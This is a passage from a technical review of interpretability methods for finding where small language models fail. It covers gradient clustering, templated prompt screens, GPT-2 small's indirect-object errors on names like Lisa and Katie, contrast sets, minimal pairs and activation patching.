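Researchers can also cluster tokens by how a model predicts them. Michaud and colleagues propose that language models learn many separate skills, and that gradients can be used to identify tokens that depend on the same skill. The gradient of the loss on a token has one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. If two predictions use the same part of the model, their gradients should be large for the same parameters.

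1. Choose tokens on which the model's loss is below 0.1, and leave out those it could have copied.
2. Compute the gradient for each token, using only the parameters of the attention heads and MLP layers, and scale it to length 1.
3. For each pair of tokens, take the cosine *c* of the angle between the gradients and convert it to a similarity, 1 − arccos(*c*)/π. This is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite.
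4. Give the table of similarities to a spectral clustering algorithm, which divides the tokens into a chosen number of groups.

Michaud and colleagues ran this on the 19-million-parameter Pythia model, grouping 10,000 tokens into 400 clusters. Many clusters were coherent. Most consisted of cases with the same next token, usually for a shared reason. Some were more abstract, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence, where the right answer was a different number each time. In TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained cases of "time" after "Once upon a". Another seemed to involve choosing the correct noun from those mentioned earlier, which is closer to IOI.

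Cluster size is a poor guide to how common a behaviour is. On an artificial task with known subtasks, cluster sizes fell off more slowly than the true frequencies did. The method also needs a lot of memory, since ten thousand gradients of 19 million numbers would take up about 760 gigabytes at four bytes each. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection, which made it possible to cluster 100,000 tokens on Pythia-70M with a simpler algorithm.

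The same work then ran an automatic circuit search on each cluster and found that two clusters that had looked uniform combined several mechanisms. In one, where the next token was always "to", part of the model responded to words that "to" can follow directly, as in "They were excited to", and another part responded to cases with an object in between, as in "They asked us to". A cluster is therefore a candidate task, and a researcher still has to check whether its members share a mechanism. For this check, Rai and colleagues cluster a task's prompts by how much each connection matters on each prompt. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) clusters continuations sampled from a model by both their meaning and their internal attributions.

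Gradient clustering has two drawbacks for a study of failures. It starts from confident, correct predictions, so it can't find the names on which GPT-2 small fails. It also uses the model's internals to choose the cases, so it isn't strictly a behavioural screen. If someone selects prompts because their gradients are alike and then finds that the model processes them alike, part of that result comes from the selection.

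### Describing and predicting errors

If a researcher already has a collection of wrong answers, a stronger model can sort them. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method for doing this.

1. For each wrong answer, give the stronger model the question, the reference answer if there is one, and correct answers from other models. It lists what a right answer needs, checks the wrong answer against the list, and writes a short label for the first major error.
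2. Feed the labels to a language model in batches. It proposes categories from the first batch, revises them after each further batch, and reviews the final list.
3. Assign every error to a category. If finer distinctions are useful, repeat the second and third steps within a category.

The ErrorMap procedure produced ErrorAtlas, a list of 17 error categories, from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The categories include computation errors, omitted elements and misread instructions, and they cover 95.2% of the failures. To check the assignments, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues had another model choose between the assigned category and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often obviously wrong.

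Naming an error after the test it came from can be misleading. On three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning, about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning, such as miscounting or leaving out part of the answer.

The method needs answers long enough to show what went wrong, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out tasks whose outputs are bare labels. The models they compare in detail, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mixtral 8x22B, are far larger than GPT-2 small. When GPT-2 small writes "John" instead of "Mary", the output is a single token, and a stronger model could report only that the name is wrong. The stronger model might still help by suggesting what a group of failed prompts has in common, if the researcher tests each suggestion on new prompts.

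Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, try to predict a model's errors without looking at its answer. They propose that a model is more likely to make errors on an input sentence whose words it predicts poorly.

1. Run the model on a task with known answers, and mark each item as right or wrong.
2. For each token in the input sentence, compute its surprisal (−log₂ *p*), the entropy of the model's predictions at that point, and two related scores. Take the mean and the maximum of each over the sentence. If the dataset marks a difficult phrase, compute further scores for that phrase.
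3. Train a small classifier on 80% of the items to predict which ones the model gets wrong, and test it on the remaining 20%.

Mi and colleagues applied this to idioms, metaphors and metonymy (such as "Washington" for the US government), with seven models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted errors that are real) and recall (the share of real errors that the classifier predicts). The scores look best for the smallest models, and they conclude that the gains are especially visible in those models.

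A classifier that always predicts an error does as well or better on some datasets, which casts doubt on this. Llama 3.2 1B got only 2.2% of the items right on one metonymy dataset, so always predicting an error would give an F1 of 98.9, the same as the sentence features achieve. With Qwen2.5 14B on a metaphor dataset, the features raise F1 from 0 to 26, but always predicting an error would give about 50. The clearest success is Llama 3.2 3B on idioms, where always predicting an error gives about 61, the sentence's average log probability alone gives 74.8, and the features that use the marked idiom give 79.8.

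Mi and colleagues also tried several SmolLM models with under 2 billion parameters, but these got every item wrong, so there were no successes to distinguish from failures. GPT-2 small has the opposite problem on IOI, where it rarely fails. Predicting the margin instead of the error would use all the prompts, and the surprisal of each name would be an obvious feature to try first. However, this approach only ranks the inputs of a task that someone has already chosen and does not produce new tasks.

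### How the methods compare

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Dependence on human expectations | Smallest model tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing against criteria | Hours of human time, almost no compute | Crisp rules, mostly successes | High: someone has to think of the behaviour | GPT-2 small |
| Token loss | One run over the text, then slow reading | Every token in the text, but with much copying and noise | Medium: a person has to spot the pattern | 19 million parameters |
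| Two models compared by word | Two runs over the text, an embedding model, an autoencoder and a labelling model | Differences in natural text, often in formatting; misses shared failures | Low for the grouping, medium for the labels | 7 billion |
| Gradient clustering | One gradient per token and a large similarity table | Confident, correct predictions only | Low for the grouping, medium for choosing and reading clusters | 19 million |
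| Error labelling by a stronger model | At least one call to a strong model per failure | Written-out answers to existing test questions | High: people choose the tests, and the stronger model chooses the terms | Detailed comparisons only on far larger models |
| Error prediction from the input | One run per prompt and a small classifier | Risky inputs within a known task | High: the task and its answers must already exist | 0.5 billion |

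## Scanning a task with templated prompts

Once researchers have a candidate task, they need to find out which inputs the model handles correctly. They usually write a few sentences with slots, fill the slots from lists, and score the model on every resulting sentence. The program that fills the slots also records what it put in each one, so researchers can later group the scores by name, place, object or sentence structure.

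The best-known early version of this approach is CheckList. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented it as a way to find faults that ordinary benchmarks miss. It follows a practice from software engineering in which a program is tested only by its inputs and outputs. The tester lists abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation, and checks each one with up to three types of test.

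- A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. Google's commercial sentiment service misjudged 76.4% of sentences like "I didn't love the food", which came from a template with slots for the negation, the verb and the thing.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't matter. Swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines changed the service's verdict 20.8% of the time.
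- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" made the service's score noticeably more positive in 34.6% of tweets.

In a user study, people with CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

A templated screen is a large-scale version of CheckList's minimum functionality test. CheckList's other two test types, invariance and directional expectation tests, compare versions of the same input, as meaning-preserving rewrites and contrast pairs do. CheckList reports failure rates, but a screen of GPT-2 small can record margins.

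### Building the prompts

1. Write several templates that differ in structure, not only in their opening words. For IOI, Wang and colleagues wrote 15, such as "Then, B and A went to the PLACE. B gave a OBJECT to". They used each in two orders: BABA, as here, where the giver's name comes first, and ABBA, where the receiver's does.
2. List the values for each slot. Wang and colleagues had 100 English first names, 20 places and 20 objects, all single tokens. CheckList asks a language model to suggest words for a gap, and the tester throws out those that don't fit.
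3. Combine every value with every other (a full crossing), or take a sample in which each value appears equally often.
4. Save one row per prompt, with the template, the order, every slot value, the number of tokens, the position of each name, both names' logits and their combined probability.

Filling the templates with every combination of names, places and objects gives about 51 million sentences in one name order alone. A hundred names make 9,900 ordered pairs of giver and receiver. Thirteen of the templates have slots for both a place and an object, with 20 options for each, and the other two, about an argument, have neither. The total is therefore 9,900 × (13 × 20 × 20 + 2). Code that loops over places and objects for every template would also write each argument sentence 400 times, once for every unused combination. Averaging within each template first, and then across templates, gives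 each template equal weight regardless of its number of slots.

A balanced sample is much smaller. For example, the program can arrange the names in a circle and pair each giver with the next ten names as receivers. With 15 templates, two orders, and places and objects taken in rotation, this makes 30,000 prompts, and every name is the giver in 300 of them and the receiver in another 300. This sample can reveal a name on which the model does badly in general, but it covers only a tenth of the pairs, so it would probably miss a failure that occurs only when two particular names appear together.

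### The names on which GPT-2 small fails

The blog post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024), by a researcher who writes as ronakrm, reports a full crossing. It covers all the BABA templates, with every pair of names and every place and object in the lists, for a total of about 9 million sentences. (The place and object lists must have been shorter than 20 words each. About eight words each would give that total.)

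GPT-2 small gave the giver's name a higher logit than the receiver's in 1.348% of the sentences, or about 125,000. To see whether these failures had anything in common, ronakrm split the data by slot value:

1. For each value of each slot, compute the mean margin of the sentences that contain it and the mean margin of the rest.
2. Rank the values by the difference between the two means.
3. Keep only the sentences in the worst group and repeat the split inside it.

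This led first to sentences where Lisa is the giver, then to a few receivers in those sentences whose mean margins are close to zero. The table gives the published means and standard deviations for the five worst, and two columns calculated from them.

| Receiver, with Lisa as giver | Mean margin | Standard deviation | Standardised gap | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katie | 0.018 | 1.187 | 1.42 | 49% |
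| Alicia | 0.196 | 1.065 | 1.33 | 43% |
| Michelle | 0.206 | 0.938 | 1.38 | 41% |
| Samantha | 0.232 | 1.106 | 1.28 | 42% |
| Lindsay | 0.276 | 0.939 | 1.32 | 38% |

For Katie, the comparison group is all the other sentences with Lisa as the giver. Their mean margin is 1.817, with a standard deviation of 1.349. The standardised gap divides the difference in means by a typical standard deviation of the two groups:

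(1.817 − 0.018) / √((1.187² + 1.349²) / 2) = 1.799 / 1.271 ≈ 1.4

This is a large gap, though the groups still overlap. If the margins in each group are normally distributed, a random Lisa and Katie sentence has a lower margin than a random sentence from the comparison group about 84% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation also moves Michelle ahead of Alicia in the ranking, because the margins for Michelle vary less.

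The post's opening claim that "For Lisa, GPT-2 does not do IOI" is too strong. If we again assume a normal distribution, the model gets about half of the Lisa and Katie sentences wrong, but only about 9% of the other Lisa sentences. All the Lisa sentences would account for roughly 7% of the 125,000 failures, so most of the failures involve other givers.

Lisa and all five receivers have names usually given to women, so the model may be worse at distinguishing two women's names. But this pattern was noticed after seeing the results, and it rests on only five names. A better test would use the existing data to compare all same-gender pairs with all mixed pairs.

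Repeating the split inside the worst group can also miss a bad pair of names. Suppose a giver has a margin of 3.6 with every receiver except one, with whom it drops to −2. The giver's mean falls by only about 0.06, so the first split would not single out that name, and the bad pair would go unnoticed. After a full crossing, it is easy to compute the mean for all 9,900 pairs directly, using over 900 sentences for each. With so many pairs, some will have low means by chance, so the results need a correction for the number of groups compared.

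ronakrm also ran the larger models in the same family. GPT-2 Medium preferred the wrong name in 0.044% of the sentences and GPT-2 Large in 0.064%, and splitting by slot value found nothing notable in either.

### Why a good average hid the failure

Wang and colleagues reported a mean margin of 3.56, with 99.3% of prompts right. A model can have these averages and still do no better than chance on one pair of names. One pair in 9,900 is 0.01% of the data, so moving its margin from 3.56 to 0.018 lowers the overall mean by less than 0.001. Even the whole Lisa group, with a mean of about 1.8, lowers it by only about 0.02.

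Random sampling made the failure harder to see. In 100,000 random prompts, each ordered pair of names appears about ten times, spread over 15 templates and two orders. Anyone who checked the ten or so prompts for Lisa and Katie might have seen five errors, but would have had no reason to pick that pair.

The order of the names may also affect the failure rate. The 1.348% rate is for BABA sentences only, and is almost twice the 0.7% that Wang and colleagues found with both orders mixed. The comparison is rough because the word lists may differ too, but it justifies reporting the two orders separately.

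Overall accuracy can also hide failures that depend on other slots. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with eight different objects and measured 79.7% accuracy. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%), but on only 19 of the 255 others (7.5%). When they regenerated the prompts with four more random seeds, the failure rate for "the keys" was between 75% and 93.3% across all five runs. They recommend reporting IOI results by object as a default check.

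This failure differs from Lisa and Katie's because of how it was scored. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write a few tokens and counted a success only if the first word was the receiver's name. An answer of "the" therefore counts as a miss, as it does in the 92% that Mueller and colleagues report, no matter how far the receiver's name scores above the giver's. Scoring the same prompts by the margin between the two names would show whether the object affects the choice between them or only whether a name comes next.

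### Where templates mislead

Filling in templates automatically will produce some unnatural sentences. In the IOI templates, the object first appears after "a", so "apple" and "keys" don't fit, and some objects make little sense in some places. If the model does badly on a particular name or object, odd sentences may be the cause. You can check this by computing the model's average loss on the words of each prompt and comparing it between groups. You can also read a hundred randomly chosen prompts and the hundred with the lowest margins.

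A behavioural screen can include names of two or more tokens because, unlike activation patching, it doesn't need aligned positions. These names can form a separate group and be compared with names of the same length. They are worth including because ronakrm suspects that models may do worse on uncommon, non-Western and multi-token names.

GPT-2's tokenizer also gives a name such as "John" a different token at the very start of a text than after a space. All 15 IOI templates avoid this problem by opening with another word, such as "Then" or "Friends". New templates can do the same.

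A few templates can largely determine a mean over 15 of them. A name with a margin of 3 in twelve templates and −3 in the other three has a mean of 1.8, about the same as Lisa's, but the failure would be due to those three templates as much as to the name. To check for this, one can compute the gap separately in each template, then recompute the overall gap with each template left out in turn. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did a simple version of this check and found that every template's accuracy was within 4 percentage points of the overall figure. ronakrm's post gives no breakdown by template for Lisa and Katie.

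The number of templates also overstates their variety. *Dataset Release* (Muhia, 2022) contains the full list in a convenient form. In four of the templates, two people went somewhere and one gave the other something, and three of those four differ only in whether they begin with "Then", "After the lunch" or "Afterwards". The 15 templates describe about nine situations. A failure in all four "went to" sentences is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

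Using too few templates limits what the behavioural result covers. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had four, and *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) has three. The second study kept the number low so that the names would always fall at the same token positions, which simplifies the internal analysis. Its longer lists (216 names, 144 objects and 75 places) and the half of the words kept for testing partly make up for the small number of templates.

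In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually find circuits with one narrow prompt format, which leaves open whether the model uses the same components when the format changes. A screen can at least show whether the behaviour survives the change. It makes sense to write more templates than the screen needs and set some aside for this check.

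### Templates graded by difficulty

The IOI templates are meant to be equally hard. Templates can also get harder step by step, so that the screen shows where a model begins to fail. TinySQL (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025), built for interpretability research, does this for turning English requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

The requests have five levels. The first asks for columns from a table ("Show me the salary from employees"), and the later levels add sorting, then counts and averages, then filters, then a second table. The wording varies separately. The base version uses the exact names in the database, while the synonym version replaces 80% of table names and 50% of column names with other words, such as "earnings" for "salary". A third version, in freer English, covers only the first level. The program writes the base and synonym requests from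 50 sentence patterns, and each variant of the dataset has 100,000 examples.

The two scales are separate, so a researcher can hold one fixed and vary the other. If a model fails on sorted queries that use synonyms but not on sorted queries that use exact names, the wording is probably the cause.

The synonym version exists because the exact names allowed a shortcut. Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 33 million parameters on the first level, then changed the names in either the request or the database description. They found that the model took the table name from the description and the column names from the request. Since the column names in the two always agreed in the original templates, the model could copy them from the request without matching them to the database. A high score on those templates therefore didn't show that the model could do this matching.

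An important difference between TinySQL and a screen of GPT-2 small is that Harrasse and colleagues trained their models on the same kinds of template they tested. Their patching results also varied considerably between prompts of the same class, so prompts at the same difficulty level don't necessarily share a mechanism.

Wang and colleagues made the IOI task harder by inserting a sentence that repeats the receiver's name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the outing and the gift. The mean margin fell to 1.23, and the wrong name scored higher 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated the giver's name instead, the margin was 3.64 and the error rate 0.4%. This second version controls for length, and it shows that an extra sentence alone doesn't make the task harder. Every step up in difficulty should have a control like this.

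### Has anyone explained the name failure?

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, and traced some of the model's errors to its internals. The published IOI circuit reproduced only 15.2% of the 884 errors and usually gave the right name on the rest. Zhang and colleagues then searched for attention heads to add to the circuit so that it would fail on the same prompts as the full model. On a new set of prompts with 225 errors, adding these heads raised the share the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, a gain of 137 errors.

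They found that the model reaches a wrong answer in two ways. In the first, information about the object affects the heads that normally steer the name movers away from the giver. Replacing that information with what the model computes for "snack" restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. This is further evidence that the choice of object affects the answer, although the test doesn't show which property of an object matters.

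In the second route, heads in the first layer change how the model represents the receiver's name, so later heads retrieve it less well. Restoring only this change reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. In the example that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, Vanessa is the giver and Katie is the receiver, and the model answers "Vanessa".

So Katie is the receiver that the model misses in both studies. That makes the second route a plausible starting point for Lisa and Katie, but Zhang and colleagues didn't analyse that pair, and their account doesn't explain why the model does badly when Lisa is the giver. It is also unclear what separates the Lisa and Katie sentences that the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Splitting the results again by template, place and object would be a first step. Sentences with the same two names but opposite outcomes would be good candidates for a probe set.

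Nobody appears to have published the same name-by-name enumeration for newer small models. Tigges and colleagues tracked IOI circuits in the Pythia models through training but didn't compare names. The comparisons with GPT-2 Medium and Large show that the failure isn't common to the whole GPT-2 family, but both are larger models from 2019. Repeating the screen on a newer model would mainly require checking which names are still single tokens in its vocabulary.

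## Locating the change with contrast sets and reworded prompts

A templated scan can show that GPT-2 small does badly when Lisa is the giver and Katie the receiver, but every prompt in that group also has a name order, a verb, an object and a place. To find out which part matters, researchers edit one part at a time and compare the outputs. They use contrast pairs, where the answer should change, and meaning-preserving rewrites, where it shouldn't.

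A model can pass a test with reworded prompts and fail one with contrast sets, or the reverse. A model that always answers "Mary" passes every rewording of a sentence in which John gives her the milk, but fails when Mary becomes the giver. Another model might pick whichever name doesn't directly follow the comma. In "After John and Mary went to the store ...", that rule works for either giver. It fails if the sentence continues "it was John who gave", which means the same thing but puts no name directly after the comma.

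### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) introduced contrast sets because test data often share accidental patterns with the training data. In one dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the word "cat" almost never appeared when the answer was yes. A model can use such patterns to score well without doing the intended task.

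To remedy this, they had experts, usually the people who had created the dataset, make small edits to its test items. For example, they changed "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked", which reverses the order of two events. They did this for ten datasets, including film reviews, reading comprehension and grammatical parsing. Most edits took one to three minutes. The experts wrote them without looking at any model's answers, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's quirks.

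A contrast set *C(x)* is a sample of inputs *x′*, with correct answers *y′*, that lie within a small distance of an original input *x*. Experts judge this distance rather than calculating it with a formula. A model is contrast consistent on the set if its answer equals *y′* for every member. The published scores give the share of sets on which the model is contrast consistent and also answers the original input correctly.

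Accuracy fell on all ten datasets, and it fell most on DROP, a reading comprehension test, from 79.9 to 54.2. Consistency was even lower, but it has to be compared with the two accuracies, as in the table for three datasets with one edit per original. The fourth column is the product of the two accuracies, which is roughly the consistency to expect if success on one version were independent of success on the other.

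| Dataset | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edits | Product | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 79.0% | 77.8% |
| Arguments for or against a claim (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Attaching a phrase to the right word (UD English) | 64.7% | 46.0% | 29.8% | 17.3% |

Only the parser's consistency falls far below the product. The parser had to decide, for instance, whether "with" belongs to "demanded" or to "talks" in "They demanded talks with great urgency" and in "They demanded talks with local US commanders". Gardner and colleagues conclude that it nearly always chose the same attachment whatever came after the preposition, so when it got one version right it tended to get the other wrong. Consistency also falls as sets get larger, because there are more chances to fail, so it can only be compared between sets of the same size.

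To check whether the edited items were simply harder, team members who hadn't written the edits answered items from four of the datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points on the same datasets. A contrast set can show that a model fails near a given input, but passing doesn't show that the model would handle other edits, since nobody can write them all. Gardner and colleagues also advise labelling each edit by type in advance. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 when the edit added a reasoning step and 47.3 when it reordered events.

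### Separating a response from a fixed preference

With margins, a contrast pair gives more than a pass or a fail. Let *d* be the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary", subtracted in the same order for both prompts. In the milk pair, *d* is 4.276 when Mary gives and −2.738 when John gives. Half the sum and half the difference of these values separate two things:

preference = (4.276 − 2.738) / 2 = 0.769

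response = (4.276 + 2.738) / 2 = 3.507

GPT-2 small favours "John" by 0.769 on average across the two prompts, and the margin is 3.507 above or below that average depending on who gives the milk. The model gets both prompts right only if this shift is larger than the average preference, whichever name that preference favours.

For Lisa and Katie, this would narrow down what has gone wrong. The mean margin is 0.018 when Lisa is the giver. If it were 3.6 when Katie is the giver, the model's response to the giver would be about 1.8, and an equally large preference for "Lisa" would be cancelling it when Lisa is the giver. A researcher would then look for whatever raises "Lisa". If the margin with Katie as the giver were 0.1, the model would hardly be responding to the giver at all, and the researcher would look for a fault in how it detects or passes on the repeated name.

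Swapping the giver and receiver in a fixed sentence also changes whether the giver comes first or second. Testing each name as the giver in both name orders, which takes four prompts, separates a preference for a name from a preference for a position. Changing the receiver, object and verb one at a time then shows whether the weakness is specific to this pair of names or depends on the rest of the sentence.

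### Minimal pairs from linguistics

Linguists have long used pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests language models on 67 groups of 1,000 such pairs. One pair is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". The model passes if it gives the whole grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Length and rare words also affect a sentence's probability, so the sentences in a pair have equal length and differ in at most one vocabulary item.

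To check the labels, 20 people judged five pairs from each group, and the majority agreed with the label 96.4% of the time. Individuals agreed 88.6% of the time, and GPT-2 scored 81.5%. GPT-2 scored 99.6% on pronouns such as "themselves", but 70.6% on the restrictions that make "Which is John fixing bikes?" ungrammatical.

The templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues reply that both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so a difference in probability still reflects the grammar. Their reply doesn't address a second criticism in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), that the templates often produce little variety in sentence structure.

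Many of these pairs are no use for activation patching. In the casserole pair, the first word that differs is the verb, which is also the answer. A GPT-type model processes text from left to right, so its activations before the verb are identical in both runs, and copying them from one run to the other changes nothing.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) solves this by putting the difference in the input. It starts from an older collection, SyntaxGym, which combines singular and plural subjects with singular and plural verbs. It keeps only the grammatical combinations, holds the second noun constant and cuts the sentence off before the verb. "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Because SyntaxGym has fewer than 50 items per test, the paper turns them into templates that can generate many more. Guessing would score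 50% on the resulting 29 tasks. Average accuracy rises from 62% for the 14-million-parameter Pythia model to 82% at 160 million parameters and 89% at 6.9 billion.

CausalGym also shows why interventions that involve training need a control. It tests distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the activations that makes the model switch to the other answer. As a control, Arora and colleagues replaced the two right answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", and the method could often make the model produce those too. On the 1-billion-parameter model, the method had nearly three times the effect of a direction taken from a probing classifier (10.74 against 3.66). After they subtracted the effect on the arbitrary words, the classifier's direction did better (4.24 against 3.34). Plain activation patching involves no training, so it avoids this problem.

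### From a contrast pair to a patching experiment

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair that meets the requirements of patching particularly well.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | The | key | to | the | cabinet | is |
| Second prompt | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | are |

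The steps are the same as for the milk pair. The numbers here are invented but close to the average gaps that Yao and colleagues measured.

1. Score both prompts with log *p*(is) − log *p*(are). Suppose the first gives 3.5 and the second −3.3.
2. Store the activations from the second prompt.
3. Run the first prompt again, replacing the output of one attention head at position 4 with its stored value. Suppose the score drops to −1.9.
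4. Divide the shift by the full gap: (3.5 + 1.9) / (3.5 + 3.3) = 0.79. The head alone carries the model 79% of the way to the other prompt's answer.

CausalGym reports only the numerator, here 5.4, so pairs with a wider gap can produce larger scores.

Yao and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model chooses the right verb in both halves, which is contrast consistency for a set of two. Early in training, their Pythia models preferred the singular verb whether the subject was singular or plural. Scoring each prompt separately would have given them about 50%, but they scored below 2% on pairs. By the end of training, the 1-billion-parameter model got 94.8% of pairs right. Its errors, about 10 of 192 pairs, came from sentences where the second noun differed in number from the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet". Because such a noun makes one half of the pair harder than the other,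 Yao and colleagues balanced the counts of singular and plural second nouns.

Yao and colleagues kept the positions aligned by using only nouns and verbs that are single tokens in both singular and plural. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) compares the two token sequences after editing and excludes pairs of unequal length. CausalGym keeps such pairs by matching the last token of each phrase, which screens out fewer words but leaves the tokens in the middle of a long phrase unmatched.

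The two prompts in a contrast pair should differ in only one respect. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses a pair beginning "This student" and "These students", where both words mark number. If patching at the noun restores only part of the behaviour, the model may also be using "this" or "these". Beginning both prompts with "The" avoids this ambiguity, because only the noun then marks number.

The altered prompt must also have its own answer, and the model should give it. A word like "could" follows both "key" and "keys", so if it were the answer, there would be no margin between two answers. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) describes this situation for verbs whose form doesn't change, and notes that the logit of the shared answer can still change. In the greater-than task, the altered prompt sets the start year to 01, which allows almost any later year, so the score has to compare groups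 of years instead of two tokens.

Some researchers make the altered run by adding random noise to a word's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this with swapping in a real word, using 500 IOI prompts on GPT-2 small. The two methods picked out different heads. With noise, one head in the first layer appeared to harm the answer, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that no real text would, and they recommend the word swap. Unlike noise, the swap also supplies a natural wrong answer.

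Several altered prompts may meet all these conditions. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four ways of altering the input to protein language models and concludes that the choice affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism. This is reassuring, but the result may not hold for English sentences, which are very different from protein sequences. The MIB benchmark fixes one altered prompt for each original so that methods can be compared, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains.

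### How much rewording changes

Liu and Chu, whose measure of sensitivity is the change in the right token's log probability, also looked at how far apart two wordings are inside the model. If *h* is the hidden state for one wording and Δ*h* its distance from the hidden state for the other, then for small distances

|change in log probability| ≤ (size of the gradient at *h*) × Δ*h*

The gradient measures how strongly the log probability depends on the hidden state. In Llama 3.2 3B, Δ*h* grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier that pulls images of the same class together over most of its depth. They argue that language models are sensitive because they push equivalent prompts apart.

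This explanation has some gaps. A high upper limit allows a large change but doesn't cause one. The comparison is also uneven, because the image vectors were scaled to length 1 and so can be at most 2 apart, while a distance of 70 can only come from unscaled vectors. Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth, so the distance between them could grow even if their directions stayed equally similar. Forcing Δ*h* to zero at a chosen layer reduced sensitivity, but making two hidden states equal removes much of the difference that could reach the output.

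Liu and Chu's comparison of edits is more useful for planning a screen. On Qwen1.5-4B, changing the order of tokens moved the hidden state further than replacing a token with a synonym. Typing errors moved it further than changes to spacing, case or punctuation, possibly because they often split a word into different tokens. Paraphrases that replaced one to three words moved it least. Liu and Chu also measured how much of the variation in logits came from the wording of the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for clearly more in every model they tried except GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, so results about template effects in larger models may not apply to GPT-2 small.

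Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models, though none from the GPT-2 or Pythia families. They measured how words act in combination. For "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the effect of the combination is

*I* = *v*(both words) − *v*(green) − *v*(hand) + *v*(neither)

where *v* is the log odds of the right answer with the other words masked. If the four values were 2.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the combination would add 1.4 beyond what the words contribute separately. They calculated such effects for every subset of the words in a question, then changed only details such as letter case and separators in the template around it.

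Larger models in the same series and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive. Adding one worked example to the prompt also reduced sensitivity considerably. When the answer changed between templates, about half of the important combinations reversed sign. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of them reversed sign or changed in size by more than a factor of two.

Qin and colleagues describe this as instability in the model's internal logic, but they calculate every effect from outputs on masked text and never examine activations. They show that two templates that produce the same answer can produce different answers when parts of the question are masked. This is a good reason to run a rewrite through the patching experiment as well as the screen, but it doesn't establish that the model uses different components for the two templates. Their score runs from 0 to 2, and any reversal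 of sign scores the full 2, even if the effects are fairly small. Even the most stable model scored 1.268.

### Is the sensitivity in the scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Hua and colleagues tested seven models, all far larger than GPT-2 small, with 12 templates per benchmark. The usual way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the likelihoods of the answer options. They instead let the model write its answer and had another language model judge whether it was correct.

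On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B varied between templates with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points under the usual method and 0.5 points with the judge. The ranking of four open models was also more consistent across templates with the judge, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.30 under the usual method. On a mathematics benchmark, where the rule-based scoring already recognised equivalent expressions, results were about as stable without a judge.

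The average can stay stable even when individual answers change. When people graded Gemma's answers to 50 of the science questions, 14% of the questions had a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. Across all six benchmarks, the figure was 27%. Hua and colleagues have strong evidence that rigid scoring exaggerates the swings in accuracy, but some sensitivity remains, so a study that needs prompts on which the answer flips would still find candidates.

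A judge is little help with GPT-2 small because the model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. The same artefact can still occur if a rewrite makes "the" or "her" a more likely continuation than either name. The combined probability of the two names then falls, but the margin between them may stay the same.

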